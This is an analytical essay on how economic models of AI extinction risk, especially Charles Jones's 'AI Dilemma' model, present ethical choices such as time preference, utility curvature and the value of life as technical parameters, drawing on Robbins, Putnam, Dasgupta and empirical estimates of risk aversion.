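# Ethical Value Judgments Presented as Technical Parameters in Economic Models of AI Catastrophe

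## How an AI catastrophe model turns values into an acceptable level of risk

Economic models of AI catastrophe weigh the possible benefits of advanced AI, much faster economic growth and perhaps longer lives, against the risk that it kills everyone. They build on older economic work about the money value of a longer or safer life. The models usually calculate a risk cutoff, the largest one-time probability of human extinction at which adopting the AI is still better than not adopting it. If the cutoff is 5%, the calculation favours adoption at a true risk of 3% but not at 10%.

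A few inputs determine the cutoff. Some are forecasts, such as how fast an economy with advanced AI would grow. Others set how much an extra dollar matters to someone who is already rich, how much the welfare of people in the next century counts today, what a year of life is worth, and whose welfare counts at all. Both kinds appear in the equations as letters with numbers attached. Critics argue that the second kind are moral choices, and that readers who see them presented as calibrated parameters will not notice.

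Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, provides a compact example that other writers have since extended. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Jones (2023) asked what risk of extinction would be worth taking for growth of 10% a year. *American Economic Review: Insights* published a revised version, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024). Since mid-2026, after both papers appeared, Jones has been on leave from Stanford to work at the Anthropic Institute, the research arm of the AI developer Anthropic, according to *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force* from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR).

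### The planner and the total

A social planner is an imagined decision-maker who chooses the policy that gives a whole society the highest total welfare. No government works like this, but economists use the planner to turn a vague question about what society should do into a definite one about which option has the highest total welfare.

To compare totals, the planner needs a formula, which economists call a social welfare function. The formula combines people's utility, a number for how well a person's life goes in a given year. In Jones's model, utility depends only on consumption, meaning the goods and services a person uses. The social welfare function determines whose utility counts and with what weight. Jones's version, which he describes as utilitarian, adds up the utility of everyone alive in each year, gives later years less weight, and adds the years together.

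The planner also needs a rule for comparing risky options. Under expected utility, the planner multiplies the welfare of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. Suppose that a society without AI has a total welfare of 100, and that with AI the total is 110 if all goes well and 0 if everyone dies. If δ is the probability of extinction, the gamble is worth 110 × (1 − δ). This equals 100 when δ is about 9.1%, so the planner accepts the gamble only if the probability of extinction is below that level.

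Multiplying both totals by a million leaves the cutoff at 9.1%. This is why population size doesn't affect Jones's answer, so a planner for eight billion people would accept the same risk as a planner for one village. The cutoff does depend on the score for extinction, and would fall to 6.25% if the planner scored extinction −50 instead of 0.

### Jones's model, piece by piece

Jones starts with a simple version in which the planner decides how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a fixed yearly chance of killing everyone. Running it for one more year adds 10% to consumption. The expected loss is the yearly risk multiplied by the value of a year of life, which Jones puts at about six years of average consumption. At a yearly risk of 1%, the loss is 6% of consumption, so the AI is worth running, at least until people become richer and value a year of life more.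 At a yearly risk of 2%, the loss is 12%, and the planner never switches it on. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

His fuller model does without any such guess. The planner makes one decision, to adopt the AI for good or never to adopt it, and all of the extinction risk falls at the moment of adoption. Instead of feeding in a risk and reading off a decision, Jones solves for the risk at which the planner is indifferent:

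cutoff = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

Here U is total welfare. The cutoff depends only on forecasts of growth and death rates and on the weights in the social welfare function, not on any estimate of how dangerous AI is.

The base case uses the following inputs, with the middle one of the three values that Jones tries for the curvature of utility.

| Input | Base value | Basis in the working paper |
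|---|---|---|
| Growth without AI (g) | 2% a year | US growth over the past 150 years |
| Growth with AI (g) | 10% a year | An assumption generous to AI |
| Utility curvature (γ) | 2 | Common practice in macroeconomics |
| Value of a year of life (v) | 6 years of average consumption | A value of about $10 million for an American life |
| Pure time preference minus birth rate (ρ − b) | 1% a year | An assumption |
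| Death rate (m) | 1% a year | Equivalent to a life expectancy of 100 years |
| Utility when dead | 0 | A normalisation |

**Utility curvature**, γ, measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. At γ = 2, doubling a person's consumption cuts the value of the next dollar to a quarter. Jones uses a standard macroeconomic formula, which for γ = 2 gives utility as u = ū − 1/c. Here c is consumption, with today's average equal to 1, and ū is a constant. As c grows, 1/c approaches zero and utility approaches ū without reaching it, so ū is an upper limit on how good a year of life can be, however rich a person becomes.

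**The value of a year of life**, v, determines the ceiling. Economists usually start with the value of a statistical life (VSL), which scales up the money people give up for small cuts in their own risk of death. If 10,000 workers each take an extra $1,000 for a job with an added 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they accept $10 million for one expected death, so the VSL is $10 million. Jones uses that figure for a 40-year-old American who might live another 40 years. Spread evenly, it comes to $250,000 per year of life. He puts average consumption at about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

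With γ = 2 and today's consumption equal to 1, v equals today's utility, so today's utility is 6 and the ceiling is 7. Doubling everyone's consumption raises utility to 6.5, and doubling it again raises it to 6.75. In the model, the price that present-day Americans put on small risks to themselves therefore determines how much better life could ever become for anyone, at any later date.

**The effective discount rate**, R, determines how much future welfare counts. Pure time preference, ρ, is the rate at which welfare counts for less only because it comes later. At 1% a year, a good year of life a century from now counts a little over a third as much as the same year today. If births outnumber deaths, later years gain weight because each contains more people whose utility goes into the total. The weight of a year therefore shrinks at rate R, which equals ρ minus the birth rate plus the death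 rate. In the base case, R is 1% plus 1%, or 2%.

Jones sets a value only for the difference ρ − b, not for ρ itself. R is 2% for a planner with a 1% time preference in a world without births, and also for a planner with a 2% time preference in a world where the birth rate is 1% a year. The model combines a moral weight and a demographic fact in a single number, and readers can't tell from the base case how much of the 2% comes from each.

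The remaining step is to add everything up over time. An amount that starts at 1 and shrinks by 2% a year adds up, over all future years, to 1/0.02, or 50. In the model, each person's utility in any year is the ceiling, v + 1, minus a shortfall of 1/c. The ceiling stays put, so only R shrinks its contribution, and it adds up to (v + 1)/R. The shortfall shrinks for two reasons at once, because later years count less and because consumption grows at the rate g, so it adds up to 1/(R + g). For γ = 2, total welfare is therefore proportional to

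U = (v + 1)/R − 1/(R + g)

Without AI, growth is 2% and U is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04, or 325. With AI, growth is 10% and U is 7/0.02 − 1/0.12, or 341.7. The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

### Reading the base case

Total welfare would be 350 if everybody lived at the ceiling from today onward. With ordinary growth of 2% a year it is 325, or 93% of that, so any technology can add at most 25 through consumption. An AI that raises growth fivefold adds 16.7, bringing the total to 341.7, all of which extinction would destroy. The highest acceptable extinction risk is the gain divided by the stake, 16.7/341.7, or about 4.9%.

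The same picture explains a result that Jones highlights. If AI brought a singularity, an immediate jump to infinite consumption, the cutoff would rise only to 7.1%, because γ = 2 puts a ceiling on utility and the planner would gain only the remaining 25 units. When γ is close to 1, the ceiling is so high that the cutoff for 10% growth rises to 35%.

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than extra consumption does. If AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, R falls to 1.5%, U with AI rises to 458, and the cutoff rises to 29%. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are in the same units, because both concern whether people are alive, so diminishing returns to consumption do not affect the trade-off between them. He also considers the objection that, with a constant birth rate, a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, and the planner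 might be accepting the risk for that growth and not for longer lives. He answers with an example in which the same number of people are born each year, everyone lives a fixed span, and the planner does not discount. Doubling the span doubles total welfare, so a utilitarian who counts only that total would accept an extinction risk of up to 50% to get it. The effect therefore does not depend on endless population growth.

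A later paper on a related question, Jones's *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. The base-case cutoff of 4.9% is just under the lower estimate, so a planner who believed the 5% figure would reject the AI by a margin of 0.1 percentage points.

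The margin is so thin that a routine change of data reverses the decision. The 2025 paper keeps the $10 million value of life but puts American consumption per person at $56,000, against $40,000 in the earlier paper. With the new figure, a year of life is worth about 4.5 years of consumption instead of 6. The cutoff rises to 6.25%, and the same planner with the same belief about the risk would now accept it. The $250,000 value for a year of life is also questionable, because it divides the value of a life evenly over 40 years, while the planner gives later years less weight.

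### The working paper and the published version

The 4.9% figure comes from the 2023 working paper, but in his August 2025 slides, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones summarizes the published article as giving a cutoff of 2% or less when γ is 2 or 3. A May 2024 SIEPR article, *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, quotes him as saying that halving mortality raises the acceptable risk from 4% to 25% or more.

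The change probably comes from the welfare function. A 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, describes a later form of Jones's model in which the planner adds up people's lifetime welfare by date of birth. One discount rate applies to the welfare of later generations, and another, which includes the chance of dying, applies to each person's own later years. The 2023 version uses a single rate for both.

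Splitting the discount rate can lower the cutoff by a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that the planner discounts later-born generations at 1% a year and each person's own later years at 2%, and leaves v, γ and the growth rates unchanged. Total welfare becomes 7/(0.01 × 0.02) − 1/((0.01 + g)(0.02 + g)), and the cutoff falls to 2.2%, less than half the original figure. More of the total now lies in the distant future, when ordinary growth of 2% would have made people rich anyway, so AI has less to add. The cutoff falls only because the planner discounts the two kinds of delay separately, with no change in the assumptions about AI and no new measurement of human behaviour.

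Jones's qualitative findings are the same in both versions, with higher curvature making the planner more cautious and longer lives making the planner more willing to accept risk. The 2023 model is small enough to check by hand, so its 4.9% is the more convenient base case, though it is not Jones's final estimate.

### Choices made before the arithmetic starts

Jones calls setting the utility of death to zero a free normalisation. He is right for one person choosing between risks to their own life, because adding the same amount to every utility doesn't change the choice. The choice depends on the gap between being alive and being dead, which v supplies. But the model also assigns zero to the empty future after extinction. The loss from extinction is then exactly the years of good life that people would have had, with nothing added for the loss of everything they might have cared about or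 carried on. A planner who believed in that further loss would set the utility of extinction below zero, as in the −50 example, and accept less risk.

Adding up welfare is also a choice. In Jones's model, the certain death of 10% of the population is equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person faces the same 10% chance of death either way. Jones notes in his conclusion that many people instinctively see the two as different, and that this could lead to more conservative cutoffs.

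The sum also treats everyone as consuming the average amount, so it leaves out how the AI's gains would be distributed. Outside the formula, Jones does discuss how people differ. Poor people gain more from an extra thousand dollars than rich people do, and might reasonably accept more risk for it. He told SIEPR that entrepreneurs who design AI systems may have a higher tolerance for risk than the average person. The planner uses the same curve for everybody, so the formula leaves out these differences.

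The model counts the welfare of humans but not of animals or digital minds (computer-based systems that have, or might have, welfare of their own). A commenter in *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth*, a thread on the online forum LessWrong, asked whether digital humans count, and doubted that extra wealth would lose its value for beings who can rapidly copy and modify themselves. The commenter also objected that the paper leaves out the vast future that extinction would forfeit, and so overvalues options that risk extinction. This objection is partly unfair, because Jones does add up the welfare of later generations. However, discounting at 2% gives the very long run little weight in the total.

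Economists can calibrate a parameter descriptively, from observed behaviour such as interest rates or wages for risky jobs, or prescriptively, from ethical arguments about what ought to count. Jones's v is descriptive, based roughly on how Americans trade money against small changes in their own risk of death. The planner then applies it to people everywhere, in every later century, and to a single event that would kill all of them, although nobody's wage reflects a choice of that sort.

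### The charge, and what Jones claims

Critics charge that models of this kind present moral choices in technical form. A reader sees γ = 2 and v = 6 next to a growth rate of 2%, along with references to the macroeconomics literature and the practice of government agencies, and takes all three for facts of the same type. But someone who thinks that extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths, or that a person born in 2200 matters as much as one born today, has made no economic mistake. The disagreement is about ethics, which is not visible in the final cutoff. Jones's 2025 slides introduce the exercise with the question of what "standard economic analysis" implies. "Standard" accurately describes what economists usually do, but common use is not a reason to apply the same settings to a decision about the survival of the species.

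When γ is 1 or less, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for a singularity. Jones writes that this "strikes me as unappealing" and adds that the economics literature mostly uses values above 1. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, a LessWrong post that works through the equations, likewise defends a ceiling on utility as a good assumption for such a risky decision. In both cases, a judgment about which gambles are acceptable helps determine the parameter, which is then used to calculate the acceptable risk. This is a respectable way to reason in ethics, where people often revise a principle when they dislike its consequences, but it is not measurement.

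Jones is open about all of this. He begins the working paper by saying that its goal is not an exact answer, because the answer depends on parameters that nobody can quantify precisely, and he ends by saying that it offers no sharp verdict on whether to shut AI down. SIEPR reports his caution that none of the results are predictive or prescriptive. His tables show cutoffs ranging from under 1% to over 99% as he changes the curvature, the growth rate, the death rate and the discount rate. In the 2025 draft on spending, he writes that calibrating the value of future generations raises "complicated philosophical issues", sets that value to zero in the baseline, and calls the baseline selfish. In the slides, giving future generations a modest weight raises average optimal spending on reducing AI risk from 8.1% to 18.4% of GDP.

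A narrower version of the charge still holds. The tables in the 2023 paper vary four inputs, but every row keeps v at 6, scores extinction as zero, adds up welfare across people, and counts only humans. The tables therefore show only the part of the full range of cutoffs that Jones's chosen variations produce. Jones also describes the obstacle to an exact answer as one of quantification. That is right for the growth rate under advanced AI, where better evidence would help, but no amount of evidence about wages or interest rates would settle whether the planner should count digital minds.

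## What makes a model parameter a value judgment

Dividing a model's inputs into those that evidence could settle and those it could not assumes that economists can tell facts from values. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1930s about whether they can.

### Robbins and the case for separation

Lionel Robbins, a professor at the London School of Economics, gave the classic argument for separating value judgments from economic analysis in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). Most English economists of the time accepted that an extra pound matters less to people the richer they are, so taking money from the rich and giving it to the poor raises total satisfaction, and economics therefore justifies the transfer. Robbins objected that the claim about an extra pound describes how one person ranks options, while the claim about total satisfaction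 compares the feelings of two people.

Two economists who disagree about whether A prefers bread to beer can ask A or watch what A buys. Neither method can settle whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, because A and B cannot inspect each other's minds. Robbins accepted that democracies set taxes as if equal incomes gave equal satisfaction, and he thought the assumption convenient. But if a visitor from another civilisation claimed that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from the same income, nobody could prove him wrong by observation.

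Robbins added that even if economists could measure total satisfaction, it wouldn't follow that a government ought to increase it, because a "logical gulf" separates statements about what is from statements about what ought to be. The economist and philosopher Mongin (2018) reads Robbins here as recognising an impossibility more than issuing a prohibition.

Robbins still allowed economists to discuss policy. According to him, applied economics consists of statements of the form "If you want to do this, then you must do that." An economist may assume a value and work out what follows from it. Colander argues in *What Was “It” that Robbins Was Defining?* that economists have forgotten this part of Robbins's message. On his reading, Robbins wanted the science of economics to avoid value judgments and political economy, its applied branch, to include them.

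By Robbins's standard, Jones's planner makes a comparison that science cannot support. It adds the utility of people alive today to that of much richer people later, using the same utility curve for everyone. Robbins could still have accepted the conditional claim that if you add up welfare this way and discount it at this rate, you should accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9%. He would have objected only if someone presented 4.9% as a finding of economics without those conditions.

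### Putnam's objection

The philosopher Hilary Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, argued that nobody can separate facts from values as sharply as Robbins did. Scientists choose between theories partly by judging which is simpler, more coherent or more plausible. These are judgments about how people ought to reason, and experience cannot independently justify them, because people use the same standards to interpret experience. Facts therefore depend on a kind of value, though not on moral values.

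Putnam's other argument concerns words that describe and evaluate at once, which philosophers call thick ethical concepts. His main example is "cruel". Some philosophers have tried to split the word into a neutral description, such as "causing deep suffering", and disapproval. Putnam replied that surgeons before anaesthesia caused terrible pain without being cruel, while someone who corrupts a gifted young person so that their talent is wasted may be very cruel and cause no obvious pain. A speaker has to understand the moral outlook behind the word to apply it correctly.

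Putnam also thought that separating facts from values had harmed economics. Robbins had written that people who disagree about ends are left with "thy blood or mine", or with tolerating each other. Putnam called the separation a "discussion-stopper" because people who accept it have no reason to argue about values. After Robbins, economists looked for a neutral measure of success and settled on Pareto optimality, a state in which nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. Putnam pointed out that the defeat of Nazi Germany fails this standard because it left Hitler worse off. He also asked why anyone would adopt the standard unless they already believed that each person's interests deserve equal protection, which is itself a value judgment. Amos Witztum makes a similar complaint in *Ethics and the Science of Economics* (2011), arguing that economists who ignore people's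 ends and concentrate on minimising cost have in effect adopted another end, the maximisation of wealth.

Putnam undermines the dichotomy between facts and values but keeps the distinction, according to the review *A split path to a single unified truth* in Times Higher Education. His argument therefore doesn't make sorting facts from values pointless, although it is sometimes read that way. Some claims are more factual than others, even if few are purely factual. This is enough to sort a model's inputs, provided that one category is for mixtures of fact and value.

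### Do economists agree on values?

The Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta defended his profession on different grounds in *What Do Economists Analyze and Why* (2005). He observed that in debates on social policy, economists speak as though they agree on values and differ only in how they read the facts. He rejected the conclusion of some ethicists that economics is an ethical desert. He argued that economists had built the subject more than five decades earlier on ethical foundations general enough to contain the main ethical theories as special cases, and that they now regard the matter as settled.

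In *A Response to Dasgupta* (2007), Putnam and the economist-philosopher Vivian Walsh accused Dasgupta of seriously misreading Putnam on entanglement. They also objected to the idea that work by Abram Bergson in 1938 and Paul Samuelson in 1947 had given economics ethical foundations that needed no additions. Dasgupta answered in the same issue with *Reply to Putnam and Walsh* (2007), again opening with the observation that people's ethics differ. The two sides were closer than this exchange suggests, since in 1993 Dasgupta had cited Putnam on the entanglement of theory, facts and values.

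For AI models, Dasgupta's defence is weakest at the step from a general formula to a particular one. The Bergson–Samuelson social welfare function specifies only that social welfare depends on how well each person's life goes. A utilitarian can make it a sum of everyone's welfare, and someone who cares most about the worst off can give those people's welfare extra weight. Economists may all accept the general form while disagreeing about every special case, but computing a risk cutoff requires choosing one. Climate economics supplied an example the year after Dasgupta's article. The Stern Review, a report for the British government, called for strong immediate action on climate change, and Dasgupta attributed the recommendation more to its authors' views on equity between generations than to new facts about the climate.

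### Inductive risk and mixed claims

Moral values can also affect how scientists answer a purely factual question. Richard Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) gives the best-known argument for this, which philosophers now call the argument from inductive risk. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide whether it is strong enough to accept the hypothesis. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

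Jones's base case assumes that AI raises growth to 10%, which makes 4.9% the highest acceptable risk of extinction. If AI raised growth to only 5%, the cutoff would be 3.2%, and a planner relying on the base case could accept a 4% risk that was too high at the true growth rate. The opposite mistake, turning down an AI that was worth having, would sacrifice years of growth, but the planner could reconsider later. Anyone who thinks the first mistake is worse should ask for stronger evidence before using 10%.

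The usual objection is that scientists need not accept hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. A planner who gave even odds to growth of 10% and growth of 2% could average the two welfare totals, which yields a cutoff of 2.5%. Rudner's fallback was that settling on the odds also means deciding that the evidence is good enough. Philosophers still dispute whether this works. John Norton, in *Epistemic Virtues*, denies that Rudner's paper establishes what its title claims. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that the argument is flawed, but argues anew for its conclusion in the case of scientists who advise policy makers. She broadens Rudner's assumption about how scientists must report their results, and supports his fallback by appealing to the difference between private and public decisions.

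Even if Rudner was right, that would not make the growth rate a moral parameter. The consequences of an error help determine when a forecast is good enough to use, but they don't affect whether the economy would actually grow by 5% or 10%.

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova uses the term "mixed claims" for empirical claims in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgment. For example, researchers can test whether long commutes reduce well-being only after someone has decided what well-being is. Putnam and Walsh similarly argued that people who define unemployment have to judge which situations ought to count as unemployment.

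In Jones's base case, an AI that brought 10% growth and halved the death rate would raise total welfare by 41%. This claim is partly empirical and partly ethical. Evidence about growth or mortality could refute it, but a reader who includes animals in the total, or who cares about average rather than total welfare, would reject the figure even if both forecasts came true.

### Four kinds of input

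These arguments suggest sorting a model's inputs into plain facts, facts about people's values, values that the model adopts, and mixtures of these.

Past growth is a fact, or as close to one as economics gets. Statisticians choose what to include in consumption, but given those choices, people with opposite moral views will find the same 2% annual growth in the American data. A fact can affect a model's result as much as a moral choice can. If the historical rate had been 1.5%, and Jones had projected that instead, the cutoff would be 5.9%. Growth under advanced AI is a forecast and far less certain, but it is still not a value judgment, because people could measure the growth if the AI arrived.

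The interest rate that savers accept is a fact about people's values, because it shows how they trade present goods against future ones. Wages for risky jobs likewise show how people trade money against danger. Jones's v, the value of a year of life, starts out as a fact of this sort. Someone who thinks American workers accept too little extra pay for dangerous work can still agree about how much they accept.

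The weight a model places on future welfare is a value judgment. Even if a survey showed that most people care less about the distant future, a moral philosopher could accept that result and still hold that a planner should weight all generations equally. Scoring extinction at zero is also a value judgment, because no one can observe how bad an empty future is.

Some parameters mix facts and value judgments by adding them together. The effective discount rate R, for example, combines a moral weight with birth and death rates, and an economist can separate them by reporting all three. Other quantities, such as "total welfare", have a value judgment in their definition. Without it there would be nothing to measure, so the economist has to state the standard used and let readers replace it with their own.

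A parameter can also start as a fact and become a value judgment within the same model, as Jones's v does when the planner takes an estimate of Americans' values and applies it to everyone on Earth.

### When a value judgment is disguised

The critics argue that a parameter is a disguised value judgment if it changes the model's verdict, no observation could settle its value, and the modeller presents it as if observation had settled it. Changing one input at a time in the base case, with γ kept at 2, shows which inputs meet the first two conditions.

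| Input | Change from the base case | New cutoff (base 4.9%) | Could observation settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth with AI | 10% to 5% a year | 3.2% | Yes, if the AI were built |
| Population | Eight billion people to one village | 4.9% | Yes |
| Value of a year of life | 6 to 3 years of consumption | 8.7% | What workers accept, yes; what the planner should use, no |
| Pure time preference | One percentage point lower | 3.5% | No |
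| Score for extinction | 0 to as far below zero as the AI future is above it | 2.4% | No |

Whether an input changes the verdict depends on how likely the planner thinks extinction is. If the planner puts the risk at 4%, lowering pure time preference by one percentage point changes the decision from adopting the AI to rejecting it. At 10% the planner rejects the AI either way, and at 1% accepts it either way, so the disagreement about how much weight to give future people has no practical effect. A modeller who reports only the cutoff cannot know which readers' decisions depend on the input.

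If scientific standards are themselves values, as Putnam argues, observation alone cannot settle anything, not even past growth. The premise that no observation could settle the parameter still makes sense as a claim that people who share ordinary standards of evidence, but differ in ethics, would still disagree after seeing all the data. That is true of time preference but not of growth. The premise does not imply that the choice is arbitrary. Putnam quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who held that choosing weights for the different parts of well-being takes "reasoned evaluation" and, for a whole society, public discussion. An economist who calls a parameter a value judgment can therefore still be asked for reasons.

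Whether a parameter is a value judgment is separate from how it is presented. Robbins made this distinction in a 1932 footnote. He was willing to accept, as a convenient assumption, that he and his neighbour had equal capacities for satisfaction, but it filled him with indignation to be told this as a scientific result. He objected to "the pretence that judgments of value are judgments of scientific fact".

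The same test works on the AI model. One economist might write that pure time preference is 1% a year, "in line with the literature". Another might use the same rate but explain that it gives a good year of life a century from now a little over a third of the weight of the same year today, that this is a moral choice, and that a rate of zero would lower the cutoff to 3.5%. Both get the same answer. In both papers the parameter changes the cutoff and no data could settle its value, but only the first economist has disguised a value judgment. Jones is open about his in his 2025 draft, where he calls his own baseline selfish. The philosopher Heather Douglas argues that scientists who gave up the ideal of value-free science could discuss the factors behind their judgments more openly.

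A modeller can also disguise a value judgment without stating anything false. Suppose a paper calibrates time preference descriptively, from the interest rates that savers accept. The figures may be accurate and the source reputable. But using savers' behaviour to decide what a planner should do requires a further premise, that the planner ought to treat future generations as savers treat their own later years. Some people would defend this premise, perhaps because they think governments should follow their citizens' preferences. If the paper leaves it out, readers see a parameter that matches an observation and have no reason to suspect that a moral claim connects the two.

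## Utility curvature as a measure of risk aversion and of inequality aversion

Utility curvature, γ, is harder to classify than growth or time preference because economists use the same number to answer several different questions, some about how people behave and others about how a planner ought to treat people. The value chosen matters a great deal in Jones's model, where lowering γ from 3 to just above 1 raises the cutoff from 1.9% to 35%.

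### Four questions with one answer

γ is the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when a person's consumption rises by 1%. An appendix to *Why wait?* (2026) shows that the same number measures aversion to risk and the fall in the value of extra consumption as people get richer over time. It has at least four uses in models of AI catastrophe.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether a person will consume today's average amount or four times as much. The average outcome is 2.5 times today's average. A risk-averse person would accept a smaller amount for certain, and economists call the smallest amount they would accept the certainty equivalent. It is 2 times today's average at γ = 1, 1.6 times at γ = 2 and about 1.4 times at γ = 3.

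If consumption grows by 2% a year, an extra dollar loses value at γ times 2% a year. A person with γ = 2 will therefore save more only if the return exceeds 4% a year, even if they have no time preference.

**Inequality.** A planner with γ = 2 values a dollar for someone with half the average consumption four times as much as a dollar for an average person, and would take up to $4 from the average person to give the poorer one $1. The same rule applies between generations. If consumption grows 2% a year, people 70 years from now will consume about four times as much as people today, so the planner values a dollar for them at about a sixteenth of a dollar today.

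In Jones's model, doubling a person's consumption multiplies the dollar value of a year of their life by 2.2 if γ is 1, by 4.3 if γ is 2 and by 8.5 if γ is 3. With a high γ, people therefore become much less willing to risk their lives as they get richer. Economists can test this by comparing what rich and poor people pay for safety.

A real person's four answers need not agree. Someone who insures everything they own may care very little about inequality without being inconsistent, but a model with a single γ rules this person out by assumption.

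### Why utility has a ceiling when γ exceeds 1

Each doubling of consumption adds 2^(1−γ) times as much utility as the doubling before it. At γ = 1 this factor is 1, so every doubling adds the same amount and utility rises without limit. At γ = 2 the factor is a half, so all future doublings together add only 1 to today's utility. For any γ above 1, utility has a ceiling 1/(γ − 1) above today's level. If today's utility is 6, the ceiling is 7 when γ is 2, 6.5 when γ is 3, and 106 when γ is 1.01.

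The ceiling depends on consumption levels that nobody has experienced. At 10% annual growth, people a century from now would consume more than 10,000 times as much as people do today, and we have no data on saving or insurance from anyone that rich. Jones assumes that γ is constant at all these levels.

Suppose instead that γ is 2 until consumption reaches ten times today's average, and 1 after that. The two versions would look the same in data from ordinary households. But in the second version, utility has no upper limit, the base-case cutoff rises from 4.9% to 8.3%, and the planner would accept any extinction risk below 100% in exchange for infinite consumption.

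### Jones's results and his reaction to them

Jones reports cutoffs for three values of γ. The other inputs keep their base values, except where AI halves the death rate.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

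In the table, raising γ from 2 to 3 cuts the acceptable risk by more than half if AI only makes people richer. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change makes little difference, because most of the gain comes from longer lives and a higher γ does little to reduce their value. The choice between 2 and 3 therefore matters less to someone who expects AI to bring large medical advances.

The simpler model, in which the planner decides how long to run the AI, gives the same pattern. At an extinction risk of 1% a year, a planner with γ = 1 runs the AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the cumulative chance of extinction is about one in three. With γ = 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the cumulative chance of extinction is 4%. With γ = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years. The planner stops when the value of a year of life has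 risen from 6 to 10 years of consumption, and it rises much faster when γ is high.

Jones told SIEPR that growth of 10% a year "would be just as good as a singularity". In the model, this is close to true at γ = 2, where the existential risk cutoffs are 4.9% for 10% growth and 7.1% for a singularity, but not near γ = 1, where they are 35% and 93%.

Jones rejects values of γ of 1 or less because he finds the singularity result "unappealing" and because economists favor higher values in the literature. The first reason is an ethical reaction and the second is a scholarly convention. Economists who estimate γ from savings are not asking how much extinction risk is acceptable, so their work cannot confirm his ethical reaction.

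It is also unclear that the reaction should count against a low γ. The unappealing result requires both a low γ and infinite consumption, and infinite output is physically impossible, so someone could keep γ = 1 and drop the singularity. The planner would then accept a risk of up to 36% for 10% growth. Many people would also find that unappealing, but they would be reacting to a different case. A high γ can also have counterintuitive results. At γ = 3, the planner would turn down unlimited wealth for everyone, forever, if it carried a 3% risk, but a person living on two dollars a day might accept that risk.

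### What the estimates measure

The post *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* defends values of γ above 1 partly on the ground that "people's measured gamma is around 1.5". Groom and Maddison (2018) get almost exactly this figure in *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*. They compare several methods, each of which needs its own assumption to infer γ from behaviour.

The tax-based estimate of γ assumes that governments set income tax so that everyone gives up the same amount of utility. γ is then the logarithm of the share of an extra pound that a taxpayer keeps, divided by the logarithm of the share of total income that the taxpayer keeps. For someone who pays 32% on the next pound and 22% overall, γ is about 1.55. Across British earners from 2000 to 2010, the estimate is 1.5. The estimate is valid only if Parliament was aiming at equal sacrifice, which nobody can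 test separately.

For **saving**, they look at how consumption growth responds to the real interest rate. People with a high γ want steady consumption, so their consumption growth hardly responds. British data from 1975 to 2011 give a γ of 1.6 if households can borrow and lend freely.

The insurance estimate of 2.2 is based on how demand for cover varies with the insurer's mark-up over expected claims. More cautious people buy more cover at a given mark-up.

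The wellbeing estimate comes from the economist Richard Layard and colleagues, who compared people's incomes with their answers to questions about life satisfaction. It is 1.3 for Britain, with a margin of error that just includes 1. The method assumes that people use the satisfaction scale in the same way.

Groom and Maddison also obtain 3.6 from the demand for food, but the margin of error is so wide that they do not consider the method useful. Their pooled estimate is 1.5, and they cannot reject the hypothesis that all the methods measure the same number (p = 0.076). They conclude that the choice of method makes little practical difference in the UK.

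The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The tax estimate receives about 85% of the weight in the pooled figure because it is much more precise than the others. Leaving it out raises the average only to 1.6, but the insurance and wellbeing estimates are almost three standard errors apart. Failing to show that the estimates differ also does not show that they are equal.

Estimates from other evidence vary more widely. In 2006 the economist Raj Chetty estimated γ from labour supply. A higher wage increases the reward for an extra hour of work, but it also makes the worker richer, so each extra dollar matters less. If γ were high, workers would cut their hours sharply after a pay rise. Chetty found that they do not, and his average estimate of γ was about 1.

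Atkinson, Dietz and colleagues (2009), in *Siblings, not triplets*, asked more than 3,000 people about risk, inequality between people living now, and inequality over time. Their answers to the three kinds of question were only weakly correlated. Groom and Maddison report median values of γ of 3 to 5 for risk, 2 to 3 for inequality between people living now, and 8.8 for inequality over time. They suspect that the wording of the hypothetical questions caused part of the spread. This is plausible, since people's survey answers may not match how they spend their money.

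Putting each estimate into the base case shows how much depends on the choice of evidence.

| Evidence | What it describes | γ | Cutoff for 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour supply | How workers respond to higher pay | About 1 | 36% |
| Reported wellbeing | How satisfaction rises with income | 1.3 | 15% |
| Income tax | How a government divides the tax burden | 1.5 | 10% |
| Saving | How households respond to interest rates | 1.6 | 9% |
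| Insurance | How much people pay to avoid losses | 2.2 | 4% |
| Survey, inequality | How people say income should be shared | 2 to 3 | 4.9% to 1.9% |
| Survey, risk | How people say they would gamble | 3 to 5 | 1.9% to 0.6% |
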